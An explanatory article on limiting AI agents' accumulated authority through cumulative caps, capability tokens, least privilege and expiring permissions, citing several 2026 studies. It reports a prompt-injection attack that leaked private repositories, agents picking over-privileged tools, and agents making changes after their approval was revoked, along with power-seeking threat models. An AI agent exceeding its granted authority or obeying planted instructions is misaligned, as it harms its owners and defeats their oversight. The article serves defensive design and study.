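# Cumulative Resource Budgets and Expiring Permissions for AI Agents

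## What builds up when plans are approved one at a time

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses actions that other software then performs, such as placing an order, editing a database, sending a message or starting another program. Controls on agents commonly work one action at a time, with a rule or a reviewer allowing or stopping each proposed step. Over weeks or months, an agent can end up with money, computing power, access rights and contracts that nobody approved as a whole, even if every step was sensible and a reviewer approved it. Cumulative caps address this by limiting the total that an agent may spend, hold or promise across many approvals, and expiring permissions do so by lapsing at a set time unless someone renews them.

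An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets its limits and answers for it. An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through tools and other agents.

### Proposing, evaluating and carrying out

Developers often split an agent's work among several components. One proposes a plan, another evaluates it, and a third carries out what the evaluator approves. Each round is a planning cycle, and the next one starts from the changed situation. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes a framework of this kind for business use, with phases for planning, criticizing, executing and verifying. The component that drafts a plan cannot approve its own changes to stored data, except in the lightest of three tiers, which skips the critic. The critic returns one of five verdicts: approve, revise, reject, ask the user, or escalate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,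 settled on a planner, a generator and an evaluator for coding sessions that run unattended for several hours.

Splitting the roles means that no component judges its own plan, but it does little to widen the evaluator's view, which usually covers one cycle and perhaps those close to it. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a system that turns numerical analysis into proofs a computer can check. Its evaluating model receives the cycle's code changes, the worker's report and some recent attempts, and returns a progress score between −2 and 2. The agents keep no memory between cycles, and anything that carries over is stored in shared files. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) likewise starts its executor, the only component permitted to change the environment deliberately, afresh in every round, with a budget for that round and without the raw record of earlier ones. Such a budget limits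 each round but does not by itself limit the number of rounds or the total used across them.

An agent without memory can still accumulate credentials and obligations. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the authority delegated to a system from the system's persistence, which covers whether its objectives, memory, credentials and obligations survive from one episode to the next. Some of these can persist without the others. For example, a planner may begin each month with an empty context while last month's passwords still work and last month's contracts are still in force.

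Some steps matter mostly for what they make possible afterwards. Opening an account with a supplier moves no goods, and a key to a database is of no use until somebody queries the database. A preparatory action is a step whose main value lies in what it makes possible in a later cycle. Long projects consist largely of such steps, and they are awkward to evaluate because most of the benefit falls outside the cycle under review. Accumulation is growth, over many approvals, in what an agent can draw on, and four things make it up:

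- compute, meaning processing time and the hardware that supplies it;
- money;
- credentials, meaning keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder use some authority;
- commitments, meaning obligations to outside parties that bind the owner after the approving cycle has ended.

Money, compute, credentials and commitments convert into one another. Money buys compute, a credential may let the agent spend from an account, and a commitment is a claim on the owner's future earnings.

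Evidence suggests that people may not approve actions carefully enough to prevent this buildup. In the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could write standing rules for an agent in advance. For most rules, they chose to have the agent ask them as it worked, and they then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. The study covers individual users of digital products, and a company's review process may well be stricter. But buildup can occur even when every approval is correct.

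### The second warehouse

Suppose a company uses a pipeline like the one described above to prepare to open a second warehouse. The pipeline runs for twelve monthly cycles with a limit of $10,000 a month. In each cycle the evaluator checks that the plan serves the warehouse project and stays under the limit, and every plan passes. The pipeline spends $8,000 a month, including the cost of its own compute. It also gains one credential a month, for example a login to a property-listing service, then an account with a freight carrier, then write access to the inventory database. In month 3 it signs a 36-month rental contract for premises at $4,000 a month, and it pays that rent out of the $8,000.

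| End of month | Spent so far | Rent outstanding | Exposure | Credentials held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 | 1 |
| 2 | $16,000 | $0 | $16,000 | 2 |
| 3 | $24,000 | $140,000 | $164,000 | 3 |
| 6 | $48,000 | $128,000 | $176,000 | 6 |
| 12 | $96,000 | $104,000 | $200,000 | 12 |

Exposure here means what the owner has paid plus what the owner must still pay. The contract totals 36 × $4,000 = $144,000. Ten payments fall in months 3 to 12, which leaves 26 payments, or $104,000, at the end of the year. Adding the $96,000 already spent gives an exposure of $200,000.

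No month broke the limit. The year's spending also stays below $120,000, the most that twelve monthly limits allow, so adding up the payments would reveal no problem. But the exposure is $200,000, which is $80,000 above that figure. Almost three-quarters of it came in month 3, when the evaluator correctly passed a plan to spend $8,000 against the $10,000 limit and the owner's exposure went from $16,000 to $164,000. After that it rose by $4,000 a month, since each month added $8,000 of spending and paid off $4,000 of rent. The company gets premises in return, so the $200,000 is not a loss, but nobody at the company ever approved that total.

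The monthly limit doesn't restrict the credentials, because holding one costs nothing. By December the pipeline uses only three of its twelve credentials, but the other nine still work. Under the principle of least privilege, a program holds only the authority its current task needs, so those nine should have been removed.

The premises, freight account and inventory write access acquired over the year are what a second warehouse needs, but they would also let someone store and ship another firm's goods at the company's expense. An empty industrial unit could also house computing hardware. The month 3 plan would have looked the same in each case, and the true answer to "does renting premises advance the warehouse project?" would have been the same. The difference appears only in the cycle that puts the resources to use, when the pipeline already has them.

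The same outcome could occur even if the agent never hid its intentions. The company might abandon the warehouse in month 10 and reassign the pipeline, or a thief might obtain the nine idle credentials. In either case, the evaluator could not have found a hidden purpose in the early plans, because none existed when it approved them.

### Bounded tasks and unbounded sequences

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposed the division into proposers, critics and implementers as an alternative to the single opaque agent that much writing on AI risk assumes. People supply goals as prompts, generative models produce many plans, independent evaluators help to choose among them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments. Models of any ability could in principle fill these roles, so any safety the arrangement offers has to come from how the roles relate. Drexler thought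 it best suited to long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

Drexler argued that a unitary agent with an open-ended goal may form secret plans to gain power, whereas in an open agency "Bounded tasks include time and budget constraints." The idea goes back at least to his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which described AI systems as services that do something "in bounded time with bounded resources". In the talk, he also expected human decision-makers to keep making the strategic choices, because strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to do so.

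This seems right for a single task. Each month of the warehouse project is a bounded task in Drexler's sense, with a deadline and a budget. But a sequence of bounded tasks need not be bounded, and the factory he names as a fitting project would take many cycles of preparatory actions to build. Drexler could fairly answer that the whole project should have a budget too. In that case the overall budget would be what limits the project, and the model doesn't include a way to set that budget or decide what it should count.

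Readers challenged this point in the replies to Drexler's post. One argued that how a system accumulates resources is among the key questions an approach to AI safety must address, and asked how an open agency would know which of a company's projects to fund, or how a nanotechnology project would power its machines and make them in large numbers. The objection is a strong one, because setting a budget requires someone who knows what the task needs, and for novel work that knowledge may come from the same models that propose the plans.

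Another reader found the contrast with unitary agents unfair because an owner could also put time and budget constraints on a single agent. That seems correct, and it weakens Drexler's case for splitting the roles, at least as a remedy for power-seeking. It is good news for the study of limits, since an owner can then cap a single agent, a pipeline or a crowd of agents on the same terms.

In a third objection, the reader argued that even if each component is mostly aligned with its users, the system as a whole still faces "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". The reply was that nobody gives the system an unlimited budget and that its future plans stay open to inspection. However, the warehouse pipeline's twelve plans were also open to inspection.

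A further reply gives a quantitative reason to doubt how much an evaluator controls. A plan for an advanced task runs to kilobytes at the very least, while choosing one plan out of N conveys only log₂ N bits of the chooser's preferences. Even a choice among four billion proposals conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes. Picking one plan out of ten every month conveys about 40 bits in a year. Everything else in the plans, including most of the preparatory steps, comes from the proposer. An evaluator that can send a plan back with comments contributes more, so these figures apply only to evaluators that do nothing but choose among plans.

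### When the total has no check of its own

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines a cumulative sum violation as a case in which actions that each comply with policy together cross a threshold. In its example, an agent buys office supplies for a company that forbids any single purchase above $100 without approval and any daily total above $250. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the single-purchase limit, but together they come to $270, which exceeds the daily limit.

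Checking each purchase more carefully would not help here, because $90 is less than $100 and the check gives the right answer all three times. The company has no check that keeps a running total. The same paper describes a different failure, in which a check on the total exists but runs too early. An insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document lists $210,000, so the account passes, but a later document brings the total to $285,000 and nobody compares it with the rule. The insurer can fix its process by running its existing check again at the end, while the purchasing company has to build a new one.

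A cumulative total can combine different kinds of quantities. Kurady and colleagues mention a loan application whose separate figures are each within their limits but whose composite risk score is not. This matters for agents because their holdings mix dollars spent, dollars promised, and credentials that have no obvious price. Kurady and colleagues cite as a precedent the American law on structuring, which forbids splitting up transactions to evade reporting requirements, so the offence lies in the series of transactions.

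The paper is a conceptual preprint with no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such violations occur in practice. Three of its four authors list addresses at one firm's domain, runctrl.ai. The arithmetic holds without an experiment. The paper also acknowledges that its remedy, a running total, works only if the total is assigned to the right party, because an agent that buys through two accounts can leave each with a total that looks acceptable.

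The company buying office supplies had set a daily limit but failed to check it. The warehouse company never set a limit, so software built to detect violations would have found none all year. The owner must first choose a limit and decide what counts toward it. A $150,000 cap on spending plus outstanding obligations would have stopped the rental contract in month 3, when the sum would have reached $164,000, but the same cap on spending alone would have stopped nothing.

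Neither cap depends on a judgment about what the pipeline is trying to achieve. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues for keeping authority outside an agent's drive, its term for the agent's own adaptive tendencies. The drive may influence which actions the system attempts, but an external authorization, with bounds on matters such as time and financial or computational budget, determines which of them go ahead, and no amount of adaptation may widen those bounds. If that is sound, an owner can limit accumulation without knowing the agent's purpose, even if that purpose changes along the way. However, the $150,000 cap would also have blocked the contract for a pipeline whose only aim was to get a warehouse.

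## Least privilege and capabilities

The principle of least privilege, which would have removed the warehouse pipeline's nine idle credentials, is about half a century older than AI agents. It comes from the design of shared computers, where one user's faulty program could destroy another user's files, and it applies to users as well as programs. A program can't misuse a right it doesn't hold, so the principle limits the damage from accidents and attacks without anyone having to predict them.

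To apply the rule, a system must record who may do what. An access control list attaches the record to the resource. A file, for example, carries a list of the users who may open it, and the system checks each request against the list. A capability attaches the record to the program instead. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, includes least privilege among its design principles and defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket". A program presents the ticket to prove its right to use the object the ticket names.

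The mechanism dates from a 1966 design in which each running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry located one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. Programs referred to a segment by its position on the list, so they could not use a segment that was not listed. A computation could start a subordinate one and grant it some of its own capabilities. It could reduce the rights it passed on, for example by letting the subordinate run a procedure but not read it, but it could not grant rights it did not have.

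A capability list is more useful than an access list for tracking accumulation, because it makes it easy for a program's owner to see what the program can reach directly. An access list instead helps a file's owner check who may open the file and remove a name.

### The compiler and the billing file

The choice also matters when a program acts on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in SYSX too. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

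Hardy explains why the obvious fixes are inadequate. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there, and it can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to it. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare modified the system to let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Access lists on individual files don't solve the problem either, because the compiler must be able to write its own statistics file, so a user could still name that file for output and destroy the statistics.

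In a capability system, the operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file can't pass the compiler a capability for it, so the accident can't happen. Each capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so the compiler no longer combines a name from one party with a right from another.

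An AI agent is open to the same confusion, since it holds its owner's credentials while it reads text written by strangers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The paper cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that only allowed reading that public repository would have prevented the attack.

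Capabilities protect an agent less completely than they protect a compiler. Tymshare's compiler always tracked which output was for whom. A language model reads its user's request and a stranger's text together and may not distinguish between them, so a model that holds capabilities for both public and private repositories can still use the wrong one. The protection comes from limiting which capabilities the agent holds while it reads the stranger's text.

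### Narrowing a capability and revoking it

Agents hand work to other agents, and under least privilege they should hand over less than they hold. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers published in 2014, make this possible without a central record of every hand-over. They rely on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and a text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose an inventory database issues a macaroon to agent A, which then delegates part of its access to agent B:

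1. The database picks a secret key K and computes s₀ = H(K, identifier). It gives A the identifier and s₀, and keeps K to itself.
2. A adds a restriction, "spare parts only", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, restriction). It gives B the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. B adds "read only" and computes s₂ = H(s₁, "read only"). It sends the database the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.
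4. The database starts from K and recomputes the chain. It accepts the request if the result matches s₂ and the request meets both restrictions.

A still has its wider version of the token, but B can't drop the first restriction because it would need s₀, which it can't recover from s₁. Any holder can therefore narrow the token it received without contacting the database, but can't widen it.

This does not settle how broad the token's scope should be at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent systems, some of which choose the scope by matching available permissions to a description of the task. A model may make that choice, and may make it badly. The cryptography guarantees only that later hand-overs stay within the chosen scope.

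To revoke the macaroon, the database deletes K. It can then no longer verify any token made from that key, so A's and B's tokens both stop working. To be able to revoke only B's access, A can add a restriction in step 2 that requires a fresh proof from a separate service, and later have the service refuse B. A restriction can also be an expiry date, after which the token lapses without anyone revoking it. In operating systems built on capabilities, the owner often hands out a capability for a small forwarding program and disconnects that program to end the access. Agents that serve several parties need a further rule. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme that keeps a shared agent accessible while at least one independent chain of authorization still leads to it, so one owner's revocation may leave the agent available to the others.

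### Capabilities that carry an amount

The capabilities described so far either permit an operation or don't, but a capability can also limit how much of a resource a program uses. In KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy helped to build, a program needs a capability called a meter in order to run. The meter holds an amount of processor time, and running the program draws down its meter and every meter above it in a hierarchy. Storage comes from a similar object, the space bank, which can also have a limit.

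The more recent seL4 system, whose core has been mathematically proven correct, handles memory similarly. A program can create new system objects only out of a capability for a block of unused memory of fixed size, and when the block is full it can create no more. For processor time, a version of seL4 has capabilities that permit a set amount in each period, such as 10 milliseconds in every 100. Because this budget refills every period, it limits the rate of use, whereas a KeyKOS meter that nobody refills limits the total. At 10 milliseconds in every 100, a program can use up to 6 minutes of processor time every hour for as long as it exists, much as the warehouse pipeline could spend $10,000 every month.

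The standard pattern for money in the capability literature is the purse. Suppose an agent holds a purse containing $8,000 and owes a carrier $500. The agent creates an empty purse of the same currency, moves $500 into it, and gives it to the carrier. The carrier then moves the money into its own purse, a transfer that works only if the purse it received is genuine. The carrier never gains access to the other $7,500. An agent can divide a purse among any number of helpers, and together they can spend no more than was in it. An ordinary payment credential lacks this property, because two agents with copies of a card that allows $500 per payment can spend twice as fast as one.

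A purse limits payments but not promises, so a purse holding the year's $96,000 would not have stopped the warehouse company's rental contract.

### Permission on paper and authority in effect

The user who destroyed Tymshare's billing records had no permission to write to the billing file but could overwrite it through the compiler. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish an agent's authority from its permissions, where a permission is a unit of policy that allows one specific operation.

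Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that an issuer can count only the permissions it has issued. Passwords stored inside tools, tokens kept by a tool server, and confused deputies add authority that doesn't appear in the count.

Agents also have permissions they don't use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis that found cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. Anyone who takes over one of those cloud accounts can use the other 99% too, but an owner who looks only at activity would see little sign of this risk.

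### No fixed minimum

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle assumes that someone can say what a program's job is. This is easy for a payroll program but harder for the coding assistant, which may summarise issues in one repository in the morning, use write access to fix a failing build in another that afternoon, and work in a third the next day. Permissions that cover all these tasks give the assistant more access than any one of them needs.

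The least privilege needed for a single task can depend on how the agent carries it out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records but doesn't specify how. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, which requires permission to disclose them. An owner who fixes the permissions in advance therefore has to guess which plan the agent will choose, and may grant too few permissions or too many.

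An owner can grant an agent broad permissions, or grant narrow ones and approve each extension. Broad permissions include authority the agent doesn't need, which an attacker could exploit by planting an instruction. Approving each extension depends on people reading the requests, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They propose giving an agent a small permanent baseline of access that it can temporarily extend, up to a limit the owner sets, with a charge for the access it holds. They illustrate the proposal with a simulation and have not yet tested it on working agents.

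### Choosing between tools that all work

If agents reliably chose the weakest tool that would do the job, broad permissions would matter less. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight domains, such as databases and healthcare. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, all able to complete the task. Two models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then removed doubtful cases. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The lower-privilege tools go through the personnel system with its usual checks, while one higher-privilege tool writes directly to the employee database.

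The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns. The benchmark counts a scenario against the agent if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege tool that would suffice. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

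Errors accounted for many of these choices. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in 5 scenarios without trying a weaker one, in 13 after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 after trying two. General safety training didn't reliably help. In one model it cut the score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

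*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, and some of its rates differ a lot from those in the first study. Llama-3.1-8B chose a stronger tool too early in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 55.9% in the first study. The two teams ran the models under different settings, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

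The rerun also showed that the benchmark's score understates how often agents use powerful tools. Every lower-privilege tool works on the second call, but the score doesn't count cases where an agent tries each of them once and then uses a powerful one. Kimi K2.5's rate was 18.0% by the benchmark's definition and 87.3% when the researchers counted every use of a powerful tool.

They then added a note on privilege to each tool's description. This reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while a note about response times did not reduce it on any model. But most of the models that improved mainly delayed using the powerful tool until they had tried the others. Combining the notes with an instruction to follow least privilege had a larger effect, raising the share of scenarios that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6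 seldom used a powerful tool under any condition, but without the notes or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

Five turns with simulated tools are very different from a year of deployment, and neither study measured what agents accumulate. Still, the results suggest that an owner can't rely on an agent to avoid a powerful tool it has access to, whereas removing the tool works regardless of what the agent prefers.

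### What official guidance asks for

Governments and vendors now ask for least privilege by name. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) place it first among ten principles in a report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. They say that an agent should have only the minimum permissions for its current task and context, that these should change with the task, and that any increase should require explicit authorization. They advise developers to tie permissions to the task rather than to the agent's lasting identity, and to check access before each tool runs. They also say that organisations that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh authorization, and that cloud platforms should provide isolated environments to run agents in. They found similar advice in guidance from Singapore, the United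 States and China, but note that it is not yet enforceable regulation.

In its July 2026 guidance, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and building roles around small tasks. The agent should have an approved list of tools and receive higher privileges only for the duration of a workflow. Microsoft warns that "temporary access that lacks an expiry mechanism becomes permanent access in practice". It describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later needs the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants broader access than intended, and never narrows it.

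Microsoft advises owners to analyse an agent's permissions in aggregate as well as role by role, because connections that may each look harmless, such as to a mailbox or a code repository, can together permit a combination of actions that nobody approved. This analysis covers what an agent holds at one time, and neither document limits what it may hold over successive tasks.

### The minimum at every step

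Suppose an agent follows all this advice. A company has 50 internal systems and asks the agent to upgrade one a week. Each Monday the owner grants a capability for a single system, limited to the operations the upgrade requires, and each Friday the owner revokes it. After 50 weeks the agent has worked on every system in the company without ever holding more access than the current upgrade required. The table compares this agent with one that has access to all 50 systems throughout.

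| | Access to all 50 systems throughout | One system a week |
|---|---|---|
| Systems held at any moment | 50 | 1 |
| System-weeks of access over the period | 2,500 | 50 |
| Different systems reached | 50 | 50 |

Weekly access is 50 times better on the first two measures and no better on the third. Which measure matters depends on the threat. A thief who steals the agent's credentials in a given week gets one system instead of 50. A flaw or hidden aim in the agent that lasts all year still reaches every system in turn, although only through the operations that the upgrades allow.

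The agent can keep information after its capability is revoked on Friday. An upgrade requires reading a system's configuration, and revocation doesn't erase the agent's notes. This weakens the argument that the agent's access is acceptable because few companies would object to a human contractor reaching all 50 systems for the same job. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa treat a session as having seen sensitive data until its context is gone, even after the access has ended. However, the 50 upgrades would probably run as 50 sessions, and notes stored outside the context would carry over from one to the next.

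Accounts and scheduled jobs that the agent creates during an upgrade can also remain after the upgrade ends. Applying least privilege strictly deals with most of these cases. For example, if an upgrade needs a new service account, the account should belong to the system's owner, and the agent's access to it should end on Friday with its other permissions.

The warehouse pipeline is a harder case. Even a strict owner would let it keep the premises, the freight account and write access to the inventory because the project needs them, so the minimum for the twelfth month includes much of what the pipeline acquired in the first eleven. Least privilege limits an agent's authority to what its current task requires, so the limit rises as the tasks grow. An owner who wants a fixed ceiling has to set it independently of the task.

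## Permissions that expire

Under least privilege, someone has to notice when an agent no longer needs a permission and remove it. Nobody did this for the warehouse pipeline, so it kept nine idle credentials. A lease ends a permission automatically at a set time or event unless it is renewed with a fresh approval. Such mechanisms are rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, counted only 72 that touch on authority. It found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

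In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed expiring permissions for shared file storage. They defined a lease as an agreement granting "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their system a workstation keeps its own copy of a file, and while its lease runs, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes and can't approve a change, the server waits for the lease to run out. An owner likewise wants an agent's permission to end even if no message gets through.

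### How long a lease should last

A short lease ends sooner when something goes wrong, but the holder must renew it more often. Gray and Cheriton calculated how renewal traffic depends on the lease's length. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and its lease lasts t seconds, one renewal request serves 1 + Rt reads, so renewal traffic falls to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be without leases. They measured 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a 10-second lease cuts renewal traffic to 1/9.64, or about a tenth, and total traffic at the server came within 5% of what a permanent lease would produce.

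By the same arithmetic, short leases suit an agent that uses a permission constantly, provided that software renews them. If a person has to approve each renewal, a longer term makes sense because approvals take up that person's attention. The term can also depend on the risk. Parkinson and colleagues divide 60 minutes by a weight for each permission, so an agent may hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. The agent can give up a permission early.

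Gray and Cheriton let each workstation check its own lease, so a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired by the server's clock. They could accept this because clock failures were rare and the workstations were cooperative. An owner can't assume that an agent will cooperate, so the issuer or the tool has to check whether the agent's permission has expired.

### Four triggers

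A fixed time limit doesn't adjust to how long the work takes. An agent that finishes its edit two minutes into a 20-minute lease keeps write access for another 18 minutes and can write any number of times before the lease expires. An agent that needs 25 minutes loses access before it finishes.

Limiting the number of times a permission can be used prevents repetition, but uses can be hard to count. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, and because the first token is spent, the issuer creates another. The user pays $1,000, even though each token was used only once. In 10,152 trials where the outcome of an action was uncertain, agents from three model families frequently repeated the call.

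Their remedy is to count uses per user confirmation rather than per token. The issuer keeps a permanent record of how many uses the confirmation allows, and a second request returns the existing record. The bank must also recognise a repeated payment by a fixed key and ignore it, because after a crash the issuer can't tell whether the first payment went through. An ordinary server that kept the same records gave the same protection as their special token format. However, even a perfect count doesn't limit how long a credential lasts, so an unused single-use credential is still valid a year later.

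An owner who grants access for a job usually intends the access to end when the job does. That requires a trustworthy signal that the job is over, which may come late or never. Some subtasks, such as watching the property market, have no natural end.

A permission can also end when the facts that justified it change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider a coding agent that a user has allowed to diagnose a failing test. The agent might later replace the local test with a tool that uses the network, save untrusted text as a standing rule, or hand the next phase to a subagent. It might also move from testing code to publishing it, which changes the task but not the agent. In their formal model, each grant lists the kinds of change under which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action would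 have been within the grant's bounds. The list covers only changes that its author foresaw and that the monitoring software can observe, and the grant never ends if nothing changes.

An owner can combine these triggers and end the permission at whichever comes first.

### A file for one edit

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools and ends permissions when a subtask ends. PORTICO enforces a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and what it may never touch. In the paper's main example, the agent must carry an optional timeout setting from one source file, api.py, into another, serialization.py. The agent starts with access to api.py, that file's test and the command that runs the test. It can request access to serialization.py but may never touch a file of packaging notes.

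1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes. No rule in the contract allows this, so the monitor refuses.
2. The agent requests serialization.py. The monitor finds the matching rule and issues handles, which are references that work only for this grant, this file and these operations. The request itself doesn't open the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The test passes, and the monitor closes the grant. The handles disappear from the options the agent sees.
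5. The agent tries an old handle again. The monitor finds that its grant has closed and refuses before anything happens to the file.

In step 4, the agent's own statements neither close nor extend the grant. If it writes that the subtask is complete, the monitor only logs the text. Once the grant ends, the agent still has the name serialization.py in its context but can't use the file without a new grant. That requires a new event the monitor trusts, such as a human approval or a new phase of the workflow.

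To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that started with the same permissions and made the same grants at the same moments, but never revoked them. Each system completed the work within the contract in 10 of 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file whose grant had closed, PORTICO refused all 10 times and the other system allowed it all 10 times. In six scripted cases, a program used a write handle once and tried it again after closure. PORTICO executed none of the six forbidden writes, while the system without revocation executed all six. The results were the same in six cases where a model received the handle and then a planted instruction to reuse it.

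These tests are small, and their outcome is close to what the design guarantees, because a system that never revokes a handle will accept an old one. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the software conforms to its protocol, and treats repeated runs as checks on reproducibility, not as independent samples. In a less predictable comparison, a variant that refused old handles but left a broad range of options in the agent's view also executed no forbidden effects. PORTICO, which hides those options, had to block fewer attempts than the variant in one set of tasks (67 against 84) but more in another (48 against 39). The protection therefore comes from refusing old handles, and it's unclear whether hiding options adds anything.

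In PORTICO's tests, tighter limits on permissions reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. On coding tasks that often needed an extra file, agents restricted to their starting permissions succeeded in 21% of runs, compared with 87% with PORTICO's temporary grants and 97% with a broad fixed list. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, the system without revocation completed all 42 combinations of task and model setup, and PORTICO completed 31. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some agents didn't ask for a new one. These failures leave a visibly unfinished task, but a permission that stays open after it is needed may go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

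PORTICO's guarantees depend on every action going through the monitor and on a catalogue that correctly maps each command to the files and effects involved. They also depend on a sound contract, because if the contract allows the wrong file, so does the monitor. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work it takes to write a good contract. The test system handled one call at a time. With several calls in progress, a grant could close after the monitor approved a call but before the call took effect, so the monitor would need to check again at the last moment.

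### Between the approval and the effect

Suppose an agent reads an approval at 10:00, prepares a software release and sends it at 10:10. If the owner withdrew the approval at 10:05, the agent's check was correct at the time, but the release is no longer approved when it goes out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied it in language-model agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks, in which a file or something else outside the agent can change after the agent checks it. Three defences together, including continuous monitoring for such changes, reduced vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs only from 12% to 8%.

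In a separate paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), Santos-Grueiro proposes moving the check to the moment of the effect. The paper starts from 17 published security notices about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of those, a user approved a script, and the product then ran a rewritten version. Thirteen of the notices concern a single product, so they don't show how common such faults are.

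Under commit-time authorization, the service that makes a change also checks the authority for it, in one indivisible step. The service must find a live approval for that exact action and confirm that the facts on which that approval depended still hold. If it checks these two conditions separately, it can allow a change that no live approval covers. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a service that checked separately for a live approval and a current version would allow a change to version 8, even though approval 4 was revoked.

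Santos-Grueiro tested how agents behave when authority changes in the middle of a task. Five models worked through 18 tasks under 16 test conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. The instructions permitted a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs out of 36 ended with the agent finishing the task by making an unauthorized change when the service had no check of its own.

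| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's figures cover fewer runs because its provider's filter against hacking misuse refused many of the requests. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. With no signal, the agent could not have detected some of the changes. Its ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 still acted without authority in 9 of those 14.

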